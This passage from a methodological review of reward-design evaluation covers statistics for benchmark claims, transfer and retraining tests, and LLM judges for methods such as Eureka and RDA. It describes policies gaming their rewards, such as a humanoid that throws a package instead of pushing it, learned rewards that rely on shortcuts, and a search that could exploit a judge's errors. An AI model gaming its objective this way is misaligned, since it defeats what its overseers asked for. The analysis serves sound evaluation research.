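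The two suites also have unequal weight in the headline figure, because the two-handed tasks make up 69% of the total. D'Oro and colleagues average within each app first so that every app counts equally. Averaging within each suite first gives 87.5% here instead of 83%.

Ma and colleagues also computed the mean, median, IQM and probability of improvement for the two-handed tasks, and Eureka led on all four measures. This is good evidence that its rewards did better on average across those particular tasks. None of these figures corrects for selecting Eureka's best search, and later groups had less success. In the rerun with GPT-4o, Eureka beat the hand-written reward on five of seven tasks (*p* = 0.45).

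The best reward from Eureka's searches with GPT-4 at least matched the designers' reward on 24 of 29 tasks and did worse on the other five, all two-handed. The claim that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of tasks" is stronger than these counts support, because the 24 include any ties. The result is encouraging evidence about new kinds of robot task, but it comes from only two suites in one simulator.

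### Many comparisons

A table with four baselines and ten environments allows 40 comparisons with the new method. If the methods were all equally good and the tests were independent, testing each comparison at the 5% level would give an 87% chance of at least one false finding.

The simplest protection against false positives from multiple tests is to name one main comparison in advance, such as the average difference from the strongest baseline over all environments. That comparison needs no correction, but an author who wants to claim wins over several baselines, or in particular environments, has to correct for the number of tests.

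The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, *m*, and counts a result as significant only if its *p*-value is no greater than that threshold. Holm's method keeps every result that Bonferroni does, and often more. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. For example, if five tests give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20, four are significant without correction. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni, where the threshold is 0.01. The first two are significant under Holm's method, because 0.011 is below 0.0125 but 0.020 is above 0.0167.

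Both methods limit the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass, and it would pass four of the five. It suits a search for environments worth studying further, while Holm is safer for claims in an abstract.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of environments that a sign test needs. With four baselines, the Bonferroni correction requires *p* below 0.0125. Seven wins out of seven do not meet that threshold, so the test needs at least eight environments, where winning all eight gives *p* = 0.008.

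### Environments where the method loses

Averages can hide losses that matter to a user. With GPT-4o, Eureka and REvolve both fell short of the designers' rewards on Ant and Humanoid, the two tasks that measure running speed, even though their averages of about 2 suggest that they write rewards twice as good as the designers'. Someone who wants a reward for a running robot would learn more from the results on those two tasks than from the average.

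A paper should report the size and uncertainty of each loss to the baseline. Eureka's speed on Ant was 5.77, against 6.75 for the hand-written reward, a shortfall of about 2.4 standard errors. On Humanoid it was 5.44 against 5.89, which is within the noise. The paper should also define a tie in advance, for instance as any difference in success rate below 2 percentage points, and report wins, ties and losses separately. Otherwise an author can count narrow losses as ties and narrow wins as wins.

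An explanation for a method's losses can be useful if authors present it as a hypothesis. For example, Eureka's two losses on running tasks might suggest that it handles running badly. That hypothesis needs another test, because Chang and colleagues found that Eureka with Qwen3-Max slightly beat the hand-written reward on Ant, a running task.

The table should also show whether a machine-written reward that lost to the hand-written one also did worse than the sparse reward. On a benchmark task, a user with a fitness function can train with both rewards and keep the better one, so a loss to the hand-written reward wastes only compute. A new task has no hand-written reward, so the realistic alternative is the sparse reward, and a design method that does worse than that leaves the user worse off.

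## Testing the reward itself with new learners, changed environments and the behaviour asked for

A design method can succeed in every environment even if each of its reward functions works in only one. Suppose a method designs a reward for each of three mazes, and an evaluator then trains new agents with each reward in each maze. The table gives invented success rates.

| Reward designed for | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
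|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 96% | 41% | 12% |
| Medium maze | 70% | 92% | 35% |
| Large maze | 64% | 54% | 88% |

The diagonal, where each reward is in its own maze, averages 92% and measures the design method. The other six cells average 46% and measure how well the rewards transfer. In symbols, with *M* for the environment in which the method designed the reward and *M′* for the one in which the evaluator tests it, the two scores are

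$$\text{method} = \mathbb{E}_{M'} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D(M')} \, [F_{M'}(\mathcal{A}_{M'}(R))]$$

$$\text{transfer} = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D(M)} \; \mathbb{E}_{M'} \, [F_{M'}(\mathcal{A}_{M'}(R))]$$

Both also average over RL seeds. The method score allows a new reward for each environment, while the transfer score keeps the old one.

A user who has a simulator and a fitness function for each new task can rerun the search, so they need the method to generalise. Someone who will reuse one reward, perhaps on a robot that later gets heavier arms, needs the reward itself to generalise. A user who only wants a policy for the exact training environment needs neither and can discard the reward after training.

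Measuring transfer requires no further reward searches. Ten environments give 90 pairings in which a reward designed for one environment is used to train in another. Five seeds for each pairing make 450 training runs, fewer than the 480 in six searches of 80 candidates each. The environments must share the variables that the reward code reads.

### Training a fresh agent

The simplest test of a reward is to retrain the agent and change nothing else. An evaluator freezes the reward function, trains new policies from random weights with the same learner and number of steps, and scores them with the fitness function. If the original policy succeeds 90% of the time and the new ones average 30%, the original policy owed its success to something besides the final reward. It may have had a lucky seed, as some LEARN-Opt policies seem to have had, or learned from earlier versions of the reward.

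Earlier versions matter most in preference-based learning, where the reward and an agent develop together. The agent makes some attempts at the task, a person or program says which of two attempts is better, and a neural network learns a reward from these comparisons. The agent then trains on the updated reward and makes new attempts. The usual model assumes that a judge prefers attempt 1 with probability

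$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards of the two attempts. Totals of 3 and 2, for example, give a 73% chance of preferring the first.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested whether rewards learned from preferences could train a new agent. They computed the preferences from a known true reward, so they could score every agent exactly. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, up to 8 million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

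With more training, the original agents earned higher true returns, but the fresh agents earned lower ones. Anyone who looked only at the original agents would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons explain this. An agent with 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of its attempts are good and the network gets little information about bad or middling ones. A fresh agent runs badly at first, and the reward is least reliable for bad attempts. With 1 million steps, the attempts covered the range from bad to good more evenly. This remains a hypothesis, and longer training had no clear effect of this kind in their small tabular environments.

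A related failure appears more directly in one of those small environments, which has two rooms joined by a doorway and a true reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outside room, and the network sometimes assigned high rewards to places that no agent had visited. Some fresh agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents' scores hardly changed, so only retraining revealed the improvement.

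Reward code like Eureka's is less exposed to this problem because each candidate stays fixed while an agent trains on it from scratch. RDA is more exposed because, to save compute, Lee and colleagues allow each round of training to start from the previous round's best policy. The final policy may therefore have learned part of the task from a different reward. The starting policy can matter a great deal, as it did in Eureka's pen-spinning experiment.

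### Changing the learner

A reward that passes the retraining test may still depend on the learning algorithm. A person or language model that revises a reward after each training run is fitting it to the learner used in those runs. Booth and colleagues' 2023 survey found that most practitioners design rewards by trial and error, and their paper's title includes the phrase "misdesign through overfitting". Ma and colleagues cite them when saying that a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm, and add that the same reward may perform very differently when only the algorithm's settings change.

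To measure how much a designed reward depends on the learner, an evaluator needs a control, such as a hand-written reward, because a second learner may simply be worse at the task. Suppose the designed reward gives 90% success with PPO and 60% with SAC, while the hand-written reward gives 80% and 78%. SAC can evidently learn the task, and switching from PPO to SAC lowers success by 28 percentage points more with the designed reward than with the hand-written one. The evaluator should tune SAC before this comparison, ideally on a third reward, since tuning it on the hand-written reward would favor that reward.

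Running the whole search again with a new learner tests the search method rather than a particular reward. Lee and colleagues trained all their policies with SAC, whereas the original Eureka experiments used PPO. Eureka's rewards still beat the hand-written ones on twelve ManiSkill tasks, with an average success rate of 87% against 74%. This is good evidence that the method works with SAC, but because the search itself used SAC, it doesn't show whether a reward found with PPO would also train a SAC agent.

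In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) come closer to testing the reward itself. They trained two learners, PPO and an exploration-oriented algorithm called AGAC, on the same finished reward program in a large DoorKey maze. Both reached high returns with less training than they needed on the default reward. The result shows that a reward can work with more than one algorithm, but one task and two learners are too few to support a general claim.

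### Right behavior from the wrong reward

A reward can train every new agent successfully and still reward the wrong thing. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives an example from a grid world where the goal is a block in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. A network learned the reward from examples labeled with the true values, which are much better data than human preferences would provide.

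The learned reward matched the true one closely, but a map of which pixels influenced its output suggested that it ignored where the goal had been before the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule of outputting 1 whenever no goal block is visible. In the original environment this rule agrees with the true reward, because the block disappears only when the agent covers it.

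They tested the guess on handmade inputs. When they deleted the goal block, the network's output was close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they included two goal blocks and put the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goal blocks, the output was negative.

They then trained agents in a version of the environment that always has two goals. The learned reward was now wrong nearly everywhere, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. The agents still did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because covering a goal gave more reward than not covering one.

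Michaud and colleagues also describe a change that should make the learned reward fail. If touching some object removed all the goal blocks, the learned reward would send the agent to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward. They did not run this experiment, but the prediction follows from the rule they had confirmed. A changed environment therefore reveals a faulty reward only if the change affects which behavior earns the most reward. Evaluators should look for such changes deliberately, since a random change may leave the fault hidden.

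A benchmark can itself supply a shortcut. In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network learned to use the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout the display updates one step late, so the network had to use the ball instead. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from Seaquest, the learned reward became noisy, though a policy trained on it still did fairly well. They recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari.

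Handmade inputs are even more useful for reward code, because an evaluator can read the code and choose inputs that test a suspicious line. For DoorKey, the evaluator could compute the total reward for walking in a circle, picking up and dropping the key ten times, and going straight to the goal. If either loop earns more than going to the goal, the reward has a fault that an agent may find. This check takes seconds and needs no training, but it can't show that a reward is easy to learn from, so the evaluator should still run the retraining test afterwards.

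### Changed dynamics

Singh and colleagues' 2010 equation averages fitness over a distribution of environments. An evaluator can test a finished reward the same way, by averaging fitness over many altered versions of the original environment.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give a formula for the result. They generated *N* = 100 random versions of each test environment, changing both the probabilities of moving between states and the discount factor. In version *n*, they computed the best policy under the true reward, $\pi^*_n$, and the best policy under the learned reward, $\hat\pi_n$, and measured the value *V* of both with the true reward. The normalised value loss is

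$$\Delta V = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{V_n(\pi^*_n) - V_n(\hat\pi_n)}{V_n(\pi^*_n)}$$

A loss of 0 means the learned reward always leads to a policy as good as the best one. A loss of 0.5 means the resulting policies fall short by half of the achievable value on average.

A two-state example shows how a reward can work perfectly in one environment and badly in another. An agent chooses once between trying for state X, which is truly worth 10, and going to state Y, which is truly worth 6. Trying for X succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise earns nothing, while reaching Y is certain. A learned reward correctly assigns 10 to X but assigns only 1 to Y.

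| Chance of reaching X | True value of trying for X | Best choice | Choice under the learned reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | X | X | 0 |
| 0.7 | 7 | X | X | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Y | X | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 3 | Y | X | (6 − 3)/6 = 0.50 |

The average loss is 0.17. If the designer had tested the reward only at *p* = 0.9, where the agent rightly never goes to Y, no amount of retraining would have revealed the wrong value for Y.

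This gap between fitting one environment and working in others can be large. In their smallest test environment, Yao and colleagues considered demonstrations from two experts with the same reward but different discount factors. For every pair of discount factors they tried, some reward reproduced both experts' behavior, but about 40% of those rewards had a loss above 0.5 in the changed versions of the environment. With three experts and a new algorithm that learned the discount factors along with the reward, the loss in this environment fell to 0.009. A simpler algorithm had a loss of 0.213 because it gave reward only for reaching the final state and missed the smaller rewards along the way.

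The formula divides by the best achievable value, so it gives misleading results when that value is close to zero or negative, much as the human-normalised score does. It also needs the best policies, which Yao and colleagues could compute because their problems were small. In a robot simulator, the evaluator has to train both policies, so some of the measured loss will be training noise.

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which addresses the same problem from the designer's side. It treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind, and leaves open what they would want elsewhere. In the example, an agent using it could remain uncertain about the value of Y instead of trusting the 1. Zhou and Li point out that the method assumes a reward made of weighted state features, so it does not apply directly to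 free-form code.

### Rewards learned in several environments

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether demonstrations from several environments lead to rewards that transfer better. One of their mazes has three goals and some lava. An expert who always starts from the same places in the same maze goes to the nearest goal, so even a thousand demonstrations would reveal nothing about the other two. Moving the walls forces the expert to take other routes. Their algorithm chose each maze because its current reward estimate was likely to do worst there, and after three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava.

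They ran a larger test on a continuous maze and three MuJoCo robots, changing the walls, the robots' bodies or gravity. Every method got 50 demonstrations per task. The evaluators then used the final reward to train a fresh policy in each of ten test environments where the expert had given no demonstrations. The table shows scores with standard errors, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

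| Source of the 50 demonstrations | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| Several, chosen at random | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| Several, chosen by the algorithm | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| One environment, copying the expert's actions | 22 ± 0 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

Rewards from several environments did better on average than rewards from one. Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and probably on Swimmer, but random choice did about as well on the other two robots. In the continuous maze, adding demonstrations did not significantly improve rewards from a single environment.

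Swimmer is an exception, because transferring the policy worked better there than transferring the reward. A policy that copied the expert's actions scored 130, far above the score from any of the learned rewards.

The table has no separate scores for the original environments, so readers can't tell whether a reward transferred poorly or was poor to begin with. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the learning algorithm was unstable, so some of the shortfall may not be due to the changed physics. A transfer test should always report the reward's score in its original environment, along with the score of a reference reward retrained in each changed environment.

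Language-model methods could use the same idea during the search. A simulator that runs thousands of copies of a robot at once can vary the weight or friction of each copy, so it can test each candidate reward on many variants with little extra compute. The final test then needs variants outside the range used in the search, for the same reason it needs new seeds.

### Larger mazes

Zhou and Li tested transfer to larger layouts. In their method, a person writes the outline of a reward program, which names events such as picking up a key or unlocking a door but leaves the size of each reward blank. An algorithm fills in the blanks from demonstrations. The person can also set constraints, for instance that no event earns more than reaching the goal.

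The researchers learned rewards for DoorKey, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze from ten demonstrations in each small maze, then trained agents on those rewards in larger versions. They took the KeyCorridor reward from a 6×6 grid to 10×10 and 16×16 grids, and the ObstructedMaze reward from two rooms to as many as nine. In all three families, these agents did better or learned faster than agents trained on the default reward. However, the default reward is sparse and gets harder to find as a maze grows, so it is easier to beat than a reward that a person had tuned in the large maze.

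Some of the transfer comes from the outline, which refers to events such as unlocking a door rather than to positions in the grid, so its terms keep their meaning when the maze grows. To see how much the learned values add, Zhou and Li filled the outline's blanks with random values that met the constraints, three times for each task. In the large DoorKey maze, these random rewards still beat the default. In the 10×10 KeyCorridor, agents learned more slowly with them than with the default, and in ObstructedMaze the agents started well and then got worse. The outline was therefore enough for the easiest task, but the harder ones also needed well-chosen values.

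A language model that writes reward code sets both the terms of the reward and its constants. An evaluator could run Zhou and Li's test on Eureka's or RDA's rewards by randomising the constants and keeping the rest of the code. If the scores hardly change, they depend mainly on the choice of terms, and the reward is more likely to work in a changed environment.

### Comparing rewards without training

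All these tests require training, so comparing a designed reward directly with the correct one would save a lot of compute. Correlating their outputs doesn't work well, because adding a bonus of the form γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) changes a reward's output at every step but leaves the best policy the same. Ma and colleagues found weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and the hand-written ones, but some of the difference could have been of this harmless kind.

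EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, removes such bonuses first. It replaces each reward *R* with a standard form

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\,[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')]$$

where *S*, *A* and *S′* are random states and actions, with *S* and *S′* drawn from the same distribution. If someone adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to *R*, the additions cancel and *C*(*R*) stays the same. The distance is then

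$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a sample of steps. Rewards that differ only by such a bonus or a positive scale factor have a distance of 0, opposite rewards have a distance of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5. The computation only evaluates the two functions on sampled inputs, which takes far less time than training a policy.

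The distance depends on which steps are sampled. In Michaud and colleagues' grid world, the learned reward would look nearly perfect on steps from the original environment and poor on steps with two goals. Drawing *S* and *S′* independently also produces moves that are impossible in the simulator, where a learned network's output may be arbitrary. A later distance, DARD, reduces this problem by using a model of the environment's transitions. Even a small distance does not guarantee good behaviour, because an error as small as 0.02 per step can make an agent walk in circles.

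The larger obstacle is that someone has to supply the true reward. Michaud and colleagues note that this is often possible on a benchmark but not in the situations where people want reward learning. Even on a benchmark, a hand-written reward is not the true reward if a designed one produces better behavior, and a fitness function that records success only at the end gives little information about individual steps. Without a true reward, an evaluator can still measure the distances between the rewards from ten design runs. Large distances would show that the method returns quite different rewards each time, but not which of them is right.

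### High scores for the wrong behavior

Every test so far measures behaviour with the fitness function or the true reward. A policy can score well on a benchmark's fitness function without following the instruction. In HumanoidBench's package task, Lee and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The benchmark counts the task as a success when the package reaches the target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead of pushing it.

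RDA is meant to prevent this. A model that handles images and text (GPT-5 in the experiments) splits the instruction into subtasks, looks at images from the trained policy's attempts, scores each subtask and explains what went wrong. It then revises the subtasks and the reward code. In one round on the package task, it detected that the humanoid was leaning on the box with its torso. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing without the hands no longer earned that reward.

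Lee and colleagues measured success with the benchmark's own test and used a second model, GPT-4.1, to rate alignment. GPT-4.1 rated five videos per policy, four times each, on a five-point scale, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They ran three seeds per task and gave Eureka the same language model, instructions and compute budget as RDA.

| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
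|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(For the hand-written HumanoidBench rewards, the paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 instead of the 0.16 and 0.05 in its chart.)

On the short ManiSkill tasks, success and alignment mostly go together. On HumanoidBench, RDA leads on alignment and Eureka on success. The difference between the two measures is clearest in the package task, where RDA's policy succeeded every time early in the search but had an alignment of only 0.30. Later rounds raised alignment to 0.68, an improvement that would not have shown up in a benchmark that recorded only success.

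An experiment on PlugCharger and the package task suggests that visual analysis of the attempts improves alignment most. Starting from Eureka, Lee and colleagues first let each round continue from the best earlier policy, which raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the visual analysis raised it to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks added little to alignment but increased success from 0.83 to 1.00.

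### How far to trust the judge

RDA chooses its rewards using one OpenAI model's assessments of the attempts, and another OpenAI model then rates the results. If both models make the same errors, RDA could learn to exploit them without the final ratings revealing it. Eureka doesn't have this advantage because its search never uses a visual judge. The throwing and leaning are easy to see, so the alignment gap is probably real, but its size is less certain.

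Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such models have limited context, are expensive to run and are imperfect at fine visual detail. The judge rated videos one at a time because its context was too short for comparing pairs. In the main text, they do not report comparing its ratings with human ones. The twenty ratings per policy are not all independent, because the judge rated each video four times, using the same view of the same attempt. With only four HumanoidBench tasks, even winning on all four would give *p* = 0.125 in a sign test.

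The alignment scale also doesn't distinguish between kinds of departure from the requested behaviour. On the package task, RDA's early policy leaned on the box and scored 0.30, while Eureka's reward led to throwing and scored 0.28. The scores are nearly equal, but throwing is worse when the contents are fragile.

A judge can be wrong often and still rank methods correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them. Suppose it misses 30% of real violations and wrongly flags 10% of good attempts. If method A violates the instruction in 20% of attempts and method B in 60%, the judge will flag 22% of A's attempts and 46% of B's. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, but A still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong if the judge misses one method's typical violation more often than the other's. To check for this, the evaluator can have people rate a random sample of each method's videos without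 knowing which method produced them, then compare the judge's error rates for each method.

Simple measurements can replace some of the judge's work. A program can record how often both hands touch the package and how fast the package is moving when contact ends. If evaluators write such checks from the instruction before seeing any results, they get an exact, repeatable measure and can reserve the judge for qualities that are hard to program, such as natural movement.

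### Twenty viewers, two videos

People can also judge behavior directly, as they did in a small study in the Eureka paper. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with written comments from a person who watched a humanoid learning to run and described what to correct. They then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the work two videos in random order, one of the policy trained with this human feedback and one of the policy trained on Eureka's original best reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback, although its humanoid ran a little more slowly. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

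The fitness function for this task measures forward speed, so the less popular policy was better by that measure. This supports Ma and colleagues' warning that a fitness function may not fully match what people want. However, viewers' preferences do not show whether a policy follows its instruction, because viewers may like a steady gait even if the instruction asks only for speed.

The 20 people all compared the same two policies. Their votes are decent evidence that other viewers would also prefer the first video, but they come from one pair of rewards on one task, so asking 200 people would not show whether human feedback usually helps. Each person could instead compare a different pair of policies, taken from 20 pairs of design runs spread over several tasks, which would require many more runs but no more votes.
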